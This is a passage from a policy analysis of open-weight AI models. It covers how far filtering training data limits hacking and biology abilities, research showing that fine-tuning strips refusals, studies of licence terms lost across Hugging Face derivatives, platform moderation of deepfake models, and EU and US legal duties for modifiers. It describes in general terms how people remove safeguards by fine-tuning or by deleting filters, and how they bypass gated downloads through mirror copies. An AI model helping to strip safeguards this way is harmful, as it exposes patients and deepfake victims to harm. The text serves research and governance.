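Hacking is much harder to separate from useful work. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether filtering training data can limit abilities that are closely tied to beneficial ones, such as offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity. To find a flaw in a program, an attacker has to understand what the code does, think of inputs its author did not expect, and test them. A good programmer does the same to fix the flaw. A developer could leave out collections of finished exploits, as Reflection says it did for Beam, but a model that has learned to program well may be able to work out new ones.

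Developers can also train a model in hacking more easily than in biology. A computer can immediately check whether an attack on a test program worked, so a developer can train the model on thousands of such exercises. An equivalent exercise in virology would need a laboratory and take weeks. GLM-5.3's large gains in hacking came from further training of an existing base model. Filtering therefore gives little reassurance about hacking, where the evidence that open models help attackers is strongest.

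### Sixteen unsolved problems

Casper and colleagues list 16 open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. The table puts them in plainer words.

| Area | What researchers do not yet know how to do |
|---|---|
| Training data | Predict which harms filtering prevents; filter well across languages, media and model sizes; tell when dangerous abilities will emerge from harmless data |
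| Resistance to tampering | Make a model forget something durably; change its beliefs without side effects; stop it from using harmful information that it looks up |
| Testing modified models | Build rigorous common tests; choose the modifications that reveal the worst case; find the strongest attacks and defences without trying everything; test thousands of models |
| Releasing in stages | Keep part of a model on the developer's servers without outsiders reconstructing it; make that arrangement fast and cheap; use special hardware or encryption to control access |
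| Tracing models | Mark a model so that the mark survives modification; work out the ancestry of huge numbers of models; prove how a developer trained a model |

Casper and colleagues say that with enough data and training, people can undo any model's safeguards, so resistance to tampering can only make this harder. They point out that designers often report that their defences resist thousands of training examples, while outside testers break the same kinds of defence within a few hundred steps. *TamperBench* partly addresses the lack of common tests by letting researchers try many attacks on a new defence before its designers claim that it works.

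Stephen Casper helped write *TamperBench*, *Deep Ignorance* and the list, so the three works are not independent. But experiments by Fraser and colleagues, who worked on none of them, support their conclusion that refusals are fragile.

### What the developer can still prevent after release

A developer cannot add safeguards to copies that people have already downloaded, so it can prevent only the harms it prepared for before release. Its refusal training still works for people who do not modify the weights, including careless users such as a clinic that runs the original model without testing it. Filtering the training data may also prevent some misuse of modified copies, when the misuse requires specialised knowledge that the user cannot easily supply. So far, the evidence for this comes mainly from biology and small models.

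The hospital firm is very unlikely to help anyone build a biological weapon, but it could easily ship a model that no longer handles questions about overdoses safely. The developer's most durable safeguards do little to prevent that, and its refusal training may not survive the firm's changes. Only the firm can test its version before patients depend on it, and only the firm or the hospital can add a filter or have a nurse check the model's drafts. The developer can help by publishing the examples it used for safety training.

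Neither the developer's safeguards nor the precautions of honest deployers would do much to stop a capable attacker who has the weights from using the model for hacking. The developer's main protection against this is to decide carefully whether to release the weights.

An experiment with a much stronger model could change these conclusions. A developer would train two versions that differed only in whether their training data included dangerous biology, and keep both in a secure facility. Teams with small, medium and large budgets would try to make the filtered version as useful as the unfiltered one, using search tools and any training material they could find. Biologists would grade the results on long, realistic but harmless tasks. If the team with the smallest budget succeeded within a week, developers should not rely on filtering to justify a release. If even the best-funded team fell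 far short, filtering could prevent serious biological misuse long after release.

The developer could do the same with hacking material and check how much worse the filtered version is at ordinary programming. A large loss would confirm that hacking and programming abilities are hard to separate.

Accidental loss of safeguards needs a different trial. The developer could give ordinary firms two versions of a model, one with extra protection against tampering, and let them fine-tune both on their own data. If the protected versions kept nearly all their refusals and performed as well as the others, the developer could take over some of the work of maintaining safeguards, which now falls to every firm. The hospital firm would still have to check its drafts for wrong doses.

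## Whether licences and hosting platforms can enforce limits on use

A developer that cannot stop people from changing its model can still forbid certain uses of it, and many do so by publishing an acceptable use policy that prohibits uses such as fraud or malware. People are bound by the policy only if the law or a contract requires them to follow it, and it prevents harm only if they obey it or someone acts when they don't.

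### How a restriction is meant to reach a derivative

Suppose a developer's licence forbids using its model for medical advice and requires anyone who publishes a derivative to attach the same terms. A hobbyist fine-tunes the model to sound friendlier. Someone else compresses that version to run on a laptop, and a third person merges it with a different model. If all three copy the terms, a firm that wants a model to draft replies to hospital patients will see the ban on medical advice and choose another one.

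A model built from another gets its abilities from the original's weights, but the licence terms are text on a web page that each new publisher has to copy. If a publisher leaves the licence field blank, people who later build on that model may not learn about the limits on use. Someone may also put a permissive licence on a restricted model, by mistake or on purpose. People who merge two models with different terms have to work out which terms apply, and may pick the looser ones.

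### How fast restrictions disappear

In *A governance horizon for ethical-use constraints in open-weight AI models*, Xu, Ye and colleagues (2026) checked how often this happens. They collected the public records of 2,142,823 model repositories on Hugging Face in October 2025 and found 1,033,781 links between a model and another made from it. They then measured two things at each number of steps from a model with use restrictions, counting each fine-tuning, merge, compression or similar change as one step.

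One measure is whether a derivative still visibly carries a restriction. A program read the derivative's own licence file or, if it had none, the standard text of the licence named on its page, and looked for bans on harmful uses. In a check on 200 licences, the program found 81 of the 89 restrictive ones and wrongly flagged three others. The share of derivatives with a visible restriction halved every 1.31 steps, so the share left after *h* steps is roughly 0.5 to the power of *h*/1.31:

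- after one step, 0.5^0.76, or 59%
- after three steps, 0.5^2.29, or 20%
- after seven steps, 0.5^5.34, or 2.5%

These points lie on a fitted curve that starts at 100%. The curve follows the data closely, but the actual share at each step may differ a little.

The other measure is whether an outsider could decide from public records what restrictions apply. Xu and colleagues count a derivative as undecidable if it or any of its ancestors lacks a licence they can classify, or if someone merged it from restricted and unrestricted models and left too little information to reconcile the terms. They followed 133,812 descendants of 1,916 restricted models. Only 38% of descendants one step from the original model were decidable. The share rose above half at some of the next few steps, then fell to 26% at six and 9% at seven. Seven steps is the "governance horizon" of the paper's title, the first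 distance at which no more than 20% of descendants are decidable.

The two measures can give different results for the same derivative. A derivative relabelled with a permissive licence no longer displays the original restriction but may still count as decidable, while one that does display it counts as undecidable if an ancestor has no licence. The measures also use different sets of family relationships, so subtracting one percentage from the other would be a mistake.

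The seven-step horizon is less generous than it sounds. Most derivatives are only a few steps from their source, but the records already leave 62% undecided after one step. If Xu and colleagues had set the threshold at 40% instead of 20%, the horizon would have been one step.

The audit doesn't show that anyone broke a restriction. A legal duty can still apply after the text stating it has been lost, so even if the hospital firm wants to comply, it could be bound by a medical clause that it has no practical way of finding.

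Licence terms seem to persist better in software. Xu and colleagues studied PyPI, a library of Python packages with machine-readable lists of the other packages each one depends on. Starting from packages with strict sharing requirements, they scored how restrictive the licences were at each step along the chain of dependencies. The average fell from 1 to 0.42 in two steps, then stayed between 0.30 and 0.42 for the next three. This suggests that openness alone does not make licence terms disappear, though the comparison with AI models is loose because these software licences mostly require people to share their code and do not forbid harmful uses.

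### What compulsory declarations might do

Xu and colleagues then simulated what would happen if Hugging Face filled in the missing licences. In one version, the platform gives each unlabelled model the strictest terms among its ancestors. Doing this for half of the unlabelled models hardly changed the horizon, and it worked reliably only when the platform did it for nearly all of them. Many unlabelled models have no ancestor with a recognised licence, so this method cannot give them one.

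A compulsory declaration worked better. Every model the platform targets must end up with a definite label, which defaults to "restrictive" if no ancestor supplies one. Covering a quarter of unlabelled models raised the average horizon from 7 steps to 7.3, and covering half raised it to 8.5. Covering three quarters raised it to 19.8, though individual runs at that level ranged from 8 steps to more than 30.

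The simulation counts a model as decidable once it has a label, even if the label is wrong. Someone could declare a permissive licence to escape a restriction, and the default could restrict a model whose developer never wanted any limits. Xu and colleagues therefore also propose that the platform keep a register of the terms each derivative inherits, regardless of what its publisher writes. This would help the hospital firm considerably, provided that the developers of its model disclosed what they had built it from.

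### When a permissive licence contradicts a use policy

Complete records are of limited use if the terms contradict each other. Of the 500 popular models Chae and colleagues studied, only 21.2% cited a use policy in their model cards, while 61.4% had permissive open-source licences. Apache 2.0 covered 223 models. Most developers that cited a policy had built it into a custom licence, as Meta does for Llama.

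Alibaba's Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, and most are licensed under Apache 2.0. Alibaba also publishes a usage policy that covers high-risk uses, but doesn't mention it in the model cards. Apache 2.0 gives everyone a permanent, irrevocable right to use, change and redistribute the model. Anyone who redistributes it must meet conditions such as including a copy of the licence and marking changed files, but none of the conditions restricts what people use the model for. If Alibaba objected to the hospital firm's product, the firm could answer that Alibaba had already given it permission. Chae and colleagues conclude that the licence often overrides the policy.

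### Why courts may not enforce terms that nobody accepted

A copyright licence permits copying that the law would otherwise forbid, so the owner can attach conditions without asking each user to agree. This works for software because US courts apply copyright to code. Copyright may not cover model weights, because it requires a human author and a training program sets the weights. Chae and colleagues think weights probably fall outside copyright, but courts have not settled the question.

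If they are right, a developer has to rely on a contract, which normally requires the user's agreement. US courts are generally sceptical of terms that a website links to without giving the user proper notice. In *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), for example, a federal appeals court refused to hold an online shopper to such terms. A use policy that the model card never mentions gives even less notice.

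Developers are better placed to enforce a licence if people have to click to accept its terms. Hugging Face lets developers require this, and collect contact details, before a download starts. But the platform does not verify those details (Gorwa and Veale, 2024, *Moderating Model Marketplaces*), so a fraudster can invent a name.

People can also bypass a platform's access controls. *The Brief and Wondrous Life of Open Models* (Choksi, Mandel and Benthall, 2025) examines the discussions on the page for Meta's Llama 3, where many users complained that they could not get access. Other users directed them to copies of the weights uploaded elsewhere, which people could download without clicking to accept Meta's terms.

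### A rewritten Apache licence

Chae and colleagues propose to remove the contradiction by rewriting Apache 2.0. Their version attaches Meta's Llama 4 use policy and makes obeying it a condition that overrides the licence's broad permission. After a serious breach, the developer could end the user's licence at once. The new text covers "intellectual property or other rights" as well as copyright, presumably in case copyright does not protect the weights. Anyone who publishes a derivative would have to include the licence and state in a model card that they had changed the model.

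This would make it much clearer what the hospital firm may do. A court might still not enforce the terms against someone who never accepted them, because mentioning other rights helps only if the developer holds such rights. A careless publisher could also omit the new licence from a derivative as easily as the old one.

Even a well-drafted licence can be enforced only if someone notices the breach, and a developer cannot see what people do with downloaded copies. Chae and colleagues accept this and suggest consent screens at download, reports from users, and removal of models that people repeatedly misuse.

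### The open-source objection

Supporters of open source object to use restrictions in principle. The Open Source Initiative's definition requires that anyone be allowed to use an AI system for any purpose without asking permission. On this view, legislators should decide which uses to forbid, rather than the company that publishes a tool.

Choksi and colleagues also warn that restrictions can be "governance theater" that protects the publisher from liability without doing much to reduce harm. Some clauses mainly protect the publisher's business. Llama 3's licence, for example, forbids people from using the model's outputs to train other models and bars commercial use by companies with more than 700 million monthly users.

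Enforcing licences also risks suppressing political satire. In 2023 Hugging Face removed a model that apparently let people make the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, sing. Its staff cited the licence of the underlying voice software, which forbids using the software for political activities. Gorwa and Veale note that many countries would protect such satire. Two years earlier, GitHub had received a Chinese request to remove similar tools under Chinese law, and it apparently did not remove them worldwide.

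The objection is convincing against vague or political clauses, but weaker against a narrow ban on, say, sexual images of children. Most countries already outlaw these images, though, so the clause adds little beyond giving platforms another reason to act.

### How three platforms handled early cases

A hosting platform can remove a model without first winning a lawsuit. Gorwa and Veale examined how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a site for sharing image models, used this power up to 2023.

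In 2022 a researcher fine-tuned a language model on more than 130 million posts from a message board known for extremism, and uploaded it to Hugging Face as GPT-4chan. The company had no content policy for such a case. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, first suggested leaving the files up with more warnings but switching off the online demonstration. Staff then blocked access completely, partly because they could not find a way to limit it to researchers. Hugging Face wrote a content policy that August and extended it to models the following year.

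In 2019 GitHub removed copies of DeepNude, a program that makes fake nude images from photographs of women, but several copies were still on the site in autumn 2023. In 2021 it also took down working code for attacking Microsoft's Exchange email servers. Security researchers protested because they routinely publish such code once a fix is available. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, eventually settled on a narrower rule aimed at attackers who use GitHub's own servers to deliver malware. A host that tried to remove every open-weight model with hacking skills would face similar protests, with good reason, since defenders use those models too.

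Civitai opened in 2022 with almost no moderation. By mid-2023 it had banned sexual images of real people, but it sent a model's images to a human reviewer only if the uploader had labelled the model as depicting a real person. Anyone making such images on purpose was unlikely to add that label. One user described spending an hour downloading celebrity models in case the site removed them.

### What has changed since 2023

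*Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) counted almost 35,000 models that imitate particular people, mostly on Civitai, with almost 15 million downloads in total. Civitai then banned all deepfakes of real people, under pressure from payment companies. Users uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

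The two counts may not cover the same models, but if they roughly do, about one in seven reappeared on the largest rival site. The ban probably made these models harder for a casual user to find. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) points out that it did not affect the copies people already had.

Hugging Face forbids sexual content made without the subject's consent, and it removed some models that could produce it after press investigations in 2025. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that many others remained. One user had more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of prominent people in and around politics. Most of the users named in the previous year's investigation still seemed to have accounts. Hugging Face was evidently responding to particular complaints rather than searching for similar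 models itself.

Hugging Face's record is harder to excuse where it also runs the models. It offers Spaces, web pages where anyone can try a model without installing it, so people's requests pass through its systems. In *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), the European nonprofit AI Forensics tested nine of the most popular image-editing Spaces with an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked for a topless version. Seven produced one, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes*.

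The researchers also set up decoy Spaces that recorded requests without making any images. In a week they received 1,081 requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise somebody, and 6.7%, or about 50, targeted a minor. Free, unmoderated editing tools may attract an unusual share of such users, so the percentages probably don't describe Spaces in general. But the requests do show that people looked for sexualised image editing on Hugging Face and expected to find it.

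In a separate review of nearly 500 Spaces, 3% showed signs of checking their output and none checked what users typed or uploaded, according to a letter to Delangue from the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). Paul Bouchaud, the lead researcher, told IBTimes UK (*Hugging Face Exposed as Hub for AI Deepfake Nudes*) that Hugging Face left safeguards entirely to each Space's developers, and that most added none.

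AI Forensics recommends platform-wide filters, but a filter for nudity alone would also block images that people make with consent. Bouchaud and Faddoul say in *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* that a detector has to check whether the person in the uploaded photograph is still recognisable in the result. A platform could run this check on its own test pictures before it promotes a Space, without looking at any user's photographs.

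### Scale, re-uploading and rival hosts

Hugging Face held more than 2.9 million models in July 2026, according to AI Forensics. Reviewing each one for five minutes would take about 240,000 hours, or a year's work for 120 people, and new models would keep arriving. But Choksi and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of models accounted for most downloads. Spending half an hour on each of the 29,000 most downloaded models would take about seven people a year. Hugging Face could presumably afford that, since its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in June that the company's annual revenue had passed $100 million.

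Reviewing popular models would catch many of the tools casual users find. It would miss a model that somebody trained on photographs of a former partner, which might have only one user and still do great harm. Searching for suspicious names and descriptions could find some obscure models, though uploaders can respond by using code words. Gorwa and Veale recommend such searches, along with staff who look for problem models.

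Platforms can slow down re-uploading by comparing new files with ones they have removed. This works well for exact copies but less well for models that have been fine-tuned further, because even a few steps change the file. Hosts would also have to share their lists of removed files, or each site would have to identify and ban the same model separately.

Some hosts will refuse to enforce limits. Gorwa and Veale describe Shoggoth, a peer-to-peer marketplace designed to resist moderation. They also recall that people quickly put Meta's first LLaMA model on BitTorrent, although Meta had limited it to researchers. Payment companies have some influence over commercial sites, but *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency after mainstream processors withdrew.

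The best available evidence on what happens when a major platform disappears comes from a site for sharing fake sexual images, not models. MrDeepfakes closed in May 2025, within about a week of the US House of Representatives passing a law against publishing such images. In their main study, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro followed three other forums for 48 weeks and used each forum's other pornographic sections to estimate how much fake sexual imagery people would have posted without these events. On all three, actual posting stayed at or above the estimate.

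The researchers conclude that activity moved and did not fall. Their evidence that it moved is stronger than their evidence that it did not fall. They measured the forums that gained users, so they cannot tell whether the increase there was as large as the loss at MrDeepfakes. The rise on one forum began before the closure, which makes the cause less certain. They also found no sign that the remaining forums were removing anything, so the study provides little evidence about what would happen if several large sites acted together.

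### What would settle whether platform action helps

A platform's count of removed models doesn't show whether enforcement is limiting misuse, because the count rises when uploaders become more active as well as when moderators do. A better measure is how many new fake images of real people appear anywhere, or how many people report that someone has made a fake image of them.

Hugging Face could produce good evidence on whether removing models works while clearing its backlog. Suppose its staff had a list of 2,000 people imitated by models on the site, and needed ten weeks to remove all those models. They would handle urgent cases and anything involving children first, then the rest in random order. Nobody would wait longer than the work required. Researchers would monitor the main forums and rival hosts for new images and re-uploaded models of all 2,000 people.

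Removal would be working if, by the fifth week, there were far fewer new images of people whose models were removed in the first week than of people whose models were still up. If the models were back on another site within days and the number of images had not changed, platforms would do better to spend the money on a shared list of banned files. It would also be useful to know whether removal reduced images of private individuals more than images of celebrities, since fewer strangers keep copies of models of private individuals.

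Filters on Hugging Face Spaces need a different test. If Hugging Face switched them on for all image-editing Spaces on a date that outsiders could not predict, researchers could see whether requests to similar free services rose the next day. A rise as large as the drop in requests on Hugging Face would mean that users had moved to those services.

Neither trial would reveal much about hacking or biological weapons. A platform can reduce image abuse by making it less convenient, because many of the people responsible have little skill or patience. But a capable attacker needs to download the weights only once, and may do so on the day of release.

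## Who must answer in law for a modified model

A licence binds at most the people who accept it, but a legislature can impose duties on anyone in its jurisdiction. Williams and colleagues compare three legislative approaches to modified models. Legislators could regulate the downstream developers who change a model, require upstream developers to limit the harm such changes can do, or pass no new rules and rely on negligence law and voluntary guidance.

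### Whom to regulate

If legislators regulated downstream developers directly, the hospital firm might have to register with an authority, update the original developer's documentation, test its own version, replace any safeguards it had damaged and report incidents. The main advantage is that a regulator could act against a company that had made a model more dangerous without going through the original developer. A well-meaning firm would also know its legal duties.

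Williams and colleagues compare this with aviation, where a company that wants to fit new wing tips to a certified aircraft needs a supplementary certificate. To get it, the company has to show how the change affects the whole aircraft, not only that the new part works.

Far more people modify AI models than modify aircraft, and many of them are individuals or start-ups. Compliance would cost small firms the most, relative to their size. Some might give up, and others might ignore the rules, thinking a regulator would never notice them. If thousands of firms had to write detailed safety arguments, there might be too few experts to write or check them well.

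Regulating upstream developers would involve fewer and richer companies. Legislators could require them to test which modifications would make a model dangerous, leave a safety margin, warn downstream developers about risky changes, vet customers, monitor fine-tuning and limit how much of it each customer may do. Several developers already do some of this. But Williams and colleagues concede that many of these measures are impractical for open models. An open-weight developer would have to rely mainly on testing, a safety margin and warnings.

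Upstream rules could also encourage developers to forbid modification altogether, which an open-weight developer can reliably do only by not releasing the weights. And if the rules covered only the original developer, it could get around them by setting up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning it was not allowed to do itself.

Negligence law already requires everyone to take reasonable care not to injure others. Nobody has to list the risks in advance, and a company pays only if harm occurs. A court could also use official guidance to decide what reasonable care required. But an injured patient would have to prove that a company was careless and that this caused the injury, even though the company knows far more about the model. A developer's contract terms might also require the downstream company to cover the developer's losses.

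Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for both groups and upstream rules that require developers to take likely modifications into account. They also recommend monitoring downstream developers and being ready to regulate a few of them. Regulation would apply to those who modified an already regulated model and either knowingly weakened its safeguards significantly or had other reason to think they had created an unacceptable risk. These developers would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had dealt with it.

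This rule would suit a company that removes the refusals from a powerful model and publishes the result under its own name. It would probably miss the hospital firm, whose model might lose refusals without the firm knowing. The rule would also apply to the fraudster, but he or she would not register.

In 2025, Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the harm. The scarcity of cases was a reasonable argument for waiting, but it is weaker now for image models, since researchers have counted tens of thousands of them fine-tuned to imitate particular people.

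### What EU law requires developers to disclose

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, has separate rules for general-purpose AI models and for AI systems, the products that companies build with them. The provider of a model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) count a developer as the provider even if it uploads the model to somebody else's repository. Alibaba is therefore the provider of Qwen, even when people download it from Hugging Face.

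Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation for regulators and to give separate documentation to companies that want to build on the model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, what these companies should receive includes the model's intended tasks and use policy, technical specifications, integration instructions, and information about where the training and test data came from. But the results of the provider's own evaluations are part of the documentation for regulators, who receive it only on request. Article 53 would therefore not guarantee the hospital firm the test records it most needs.

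The Model Documentation Form, part of a voluntary code of practice from July 2025, gives providers a standard way to record all this. It marks which items are for the EU's AI Office, for national authorities and for downstream companies.

Providers must also publish a summary of the content they trained on. In its template, the Commission asks them to name large public datasets and the web domains from which they collected the most text. A novelist might learn from the summary that a developer had collected text from a site that carries pirated books, but not whether the developer had used her novel.

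Providers of free and open-source models do not have to write the documentation for regulators or downstream companies, and those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a summary of the training data because, as the European Commission points out, an open release may reveal little about that data.

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the model's weights, its architecture and information on how to use it, including at least its capabilities and limitations. The licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and redistribute the model without paying. Llama 3's licence would not qualify because it restricts companies with very large user bases. The European Commission accepts narrow, proportionate bans on uses that seriously threaten safety or fundamental rights. So a developer could probably forbid making fake nudes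 of real people and keep the exemption, although the Open Source Initiative would not call that licence open source.

The exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk", a category for the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Providers of these models, open or closed, must provide all the documentation. They must also test the model against attacks, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

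A provider cannot get a model out of this category by arguing that its safeguards make it safe. This rule makes sense for open-weight models, because other people can remove the safeguards.

*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the 10^25 FLOP threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission had not committed to doing so. Raising it would make some open-weight developers exempt again, so companies building on their models would lose their right to documentation.

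The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw the model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that builds on a model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider. An order to withdraw an open-weight model would not remove existing copies.

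### When a modifier becomes a provider

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the new version. The European Commission thinks this should happen only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is whether the modification takes more than a third of the computation that went into training the original.

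For many language models, the number of training operations is roughly six times the number of parameters (the weights) times the number of tokens. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × 10^8 = 4.2 × 10^19 operations

If the original model took 10^25 operations to train, the threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. The company has used roughly 1/80,000 of that. It would have to train the model on nearly 8 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The hospital firm's 5,000 messages and replies might come to 2 million tokens.

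If the modifier does not know how much computation the original model took and cannot estimate it, the European Commission uses a fixed figure instead. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other general-purpose model. The Commission generally considers a model to be general-purpose if it took more than 10^23.

The lower figure could surprise some companies. Suppose a developer used 6 × 10^24 operations to train a 70-billion-parameter model but never published the number. A modifier that knew the number could use up to 2 × 10^24 operations without becoming a provider, but one that neither knew it nor could estimate it would reach the limit at 3.3 × 10^22. That is 60 times lower, and enough to train the model on about 80 billion tokens. A developer that withholds the number can therefore create legal duties for a modifier. In practice,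 the modifier can usually see how many parameters the model has, so it needs only a rough count of the original training tokens to estimate the number.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to document only the changes and the new training data, unless the original model has systemic risk. In that case, the modifier must notify the European Commission and take on all the duties for such models. The Commission justifies this by arguing that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a large modification would change the systemic risk.

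A company can also become a provider without training anything. If a developer outside the EU clearly rules out use of its model in the EU, and a company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, the European Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The hospital firm could then have to produce a summary of training data it had never seen, so it would be wise to choose another model.

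### What a compute threshold misses

The one-third rule measures how much computation a modification used, which is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Williams and colleagues cite research in which most techniques for improving finished models raised test scores more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have. Fine-tuning typically used less than 1% as much computation as the original training. A company could therefore make a model much more capable and stay far below the one-third threshold.

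Removing refusals takes even less work, and people can do it by accident. The threshold would not cover the hospital firm if its fine-tuning weakened the model's answers about overdoses, or a company that connected a model to hacking tools without changing the weights. Someone could also avoid the rule by stopping just below a third, and several modifiers could work on a model in turn, each adding less than that.

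The European Commission expects few current modifications to meet the threshold and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking. A lower threshold could turn thousands of small firms into providers even though their changes are harmless. But a rule based only on computation does not distinguish between those firms and a person who removes the safeguards from a dangerous model.

The European Commission may have left itself some room to count someone as a provider for removing a model's refusals with a few hours of fine-tuning. Its guidelines call the threshold of a third of the original computation "indicative", and the underlying question is whether the modification significantly changed the model. The Commission could argue that removing the refusals significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Its FAQ makes that argument harder, because it says modifiers become providers only in exceptional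 circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed that threshold. The guidelines do not bind anyone outside the Commission, so the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

### High-risk products and their suppliers

A firm that has changed a model too little to become its provider can still be the provider of a product that uses it. The AI Act has stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, which include credit scoring and some medical devices. A business that fine-tunes a general-purpose model for one of the high-risk uses the Act lists may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that brings, according to *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, a July 2026 memo from the law firm Paul, Weiss. This depends on the purpose of the fine-tuning, not the amount of training.

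If the bank fine-tuned a model to score loan applicants, its duties would begin on 2 December 2027. If the hospital firm's drafting tool counted as a medical device that needs outside assessment, the date would be 2 August 2028. The Act originally set earlier dates, but the EU postponed them in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which also rewrote parts of Article 25, on duties between companies.

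Under the new Article 25, the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model must agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. Article 25 could therefore require an open-weight developer to help a bank that provides a high-risk system built on its model, even if Article 53 exempts the developer from documenting the model for downstream companies.

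The bank would probably struggle to get a written agreement if it simply downloads the files. The developer may not know that the bank exists, and has little reason to negotiate with a company that pays it nothing. If the developer ignored its letters, the bank might have to use a different model. It could also argue that the public licence and model card amount to a written agreement, but a court might not accept that.

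The amended article also covers a company that turns somebody else's finished AI system into a high-risk one. The original provider must then tell the company about the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and give the company access for testing. The hospital firm would like something similar from the developer of its model, but the duty doesn't apply to those who supply only a model. A system provider can also avoid the duty by clearly specifying that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one, and many probably will.

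### The ban on fake intimate images

The European Union used the same regulation to ban AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The AI Act exempts many open-source systems from its rules, but not from this kind of prohibition (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*).

A provider breaks the ban by supplying a system intended for making such images. It also breaks the ban by supplying a system without reasonable safeguards if people can foreseeably and repeatedly make such images with it without "significant technical modification". A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making them, so someone who accidentally produces a nude with a badly protected image editor has not broken it.

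This sensibly puts the duty on the maker of a web page that lets visitors edit photographs, since the maker can see and block their requests. Responsibility is less clear for open-weight models. If users had to fine-tune a model on explicit pictures before it would undress people, its developer could reasonably blame them. If they only had to delete a separate filter program, which may take a minute, a court would have to decide whether that was a significant modification. Because the ban covers systems, a person who uploads only the weights of a model for undressing people might also argue that the weights are not a system.

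In the European Union, a provider that learns users are getting round its safeguards must take corrective measures, but only those that are reasonable for the way it distributed the system. An open-source developer might be expected to publish a safer version and warn people about the old one.

### American state laws and the House report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. All developers covered by the law must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so a developer must publish a transparency report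 when it releases the weights. The framework must cover the security of unreleased weights, because anyone can download released ones.

SB 53 is less clear about people who modify someone else's model. It counts both the original training and any later fine-tuning toward its threshold of 10^26 operations, presumably to stop developers from leaving out the later stages of their own training. Read literally, though, this might mean that a large bank that fine-tunes an open model already above the threshold has trained a frontier model. A narrower reading would count only the bank's own computation, and the bank would have no duties under the law. The EU's one-third rule is crude, but it settles this question for most companies.

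New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It uses the same revenue threshold, requires incident reports within 72 hours, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

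All three states place their main duties on the largest upstream developers. Those duties are very unlikely to apply to an eight-person firm that fine-tunes a model or to a hobbyist who removes a model's refusals. An audit could help the firm indirectly if it led the developer to test more carefully before release.

State officials may also struggle to enforce these laws against a Chinese developer that has no American office and posts its weights online. In November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees proposed restricting users instead. Their report recommends barring Chinese open-weight models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American models, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

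This proposal would make companies responsible for knowing where their models came from. A contractor could do that easily for a model downloaded straight from Alibaba, but much less easily for one that an American start-up had merged from four others, because public records of a model's ancestry are often incomplete. Knowing a model's origin also does little to show how later modifications have changed it.

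### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Most of these rules let a regulator punish a company but do not compensate an injured patient. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, lets the patient claim compensation. It covers products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI systems, as a product. The patient has to show that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The directive covers death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, as well as damage to private property and data. It would not help someone whom the bank unfairly refused a loan because of its model.

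Suppose the hospital firm's tool drafts a reply with twice the safe dose of a medicine, a nurse sends it without noticing the error, and the patient is hurt. The firm is liable as the maker of the product, even if the error came from the model it downloaded. The model's developer may also be liable, as the maker of a defective component. If so, the patient could claim the full amount from either company, and the two companies would settle their shares between themselves.

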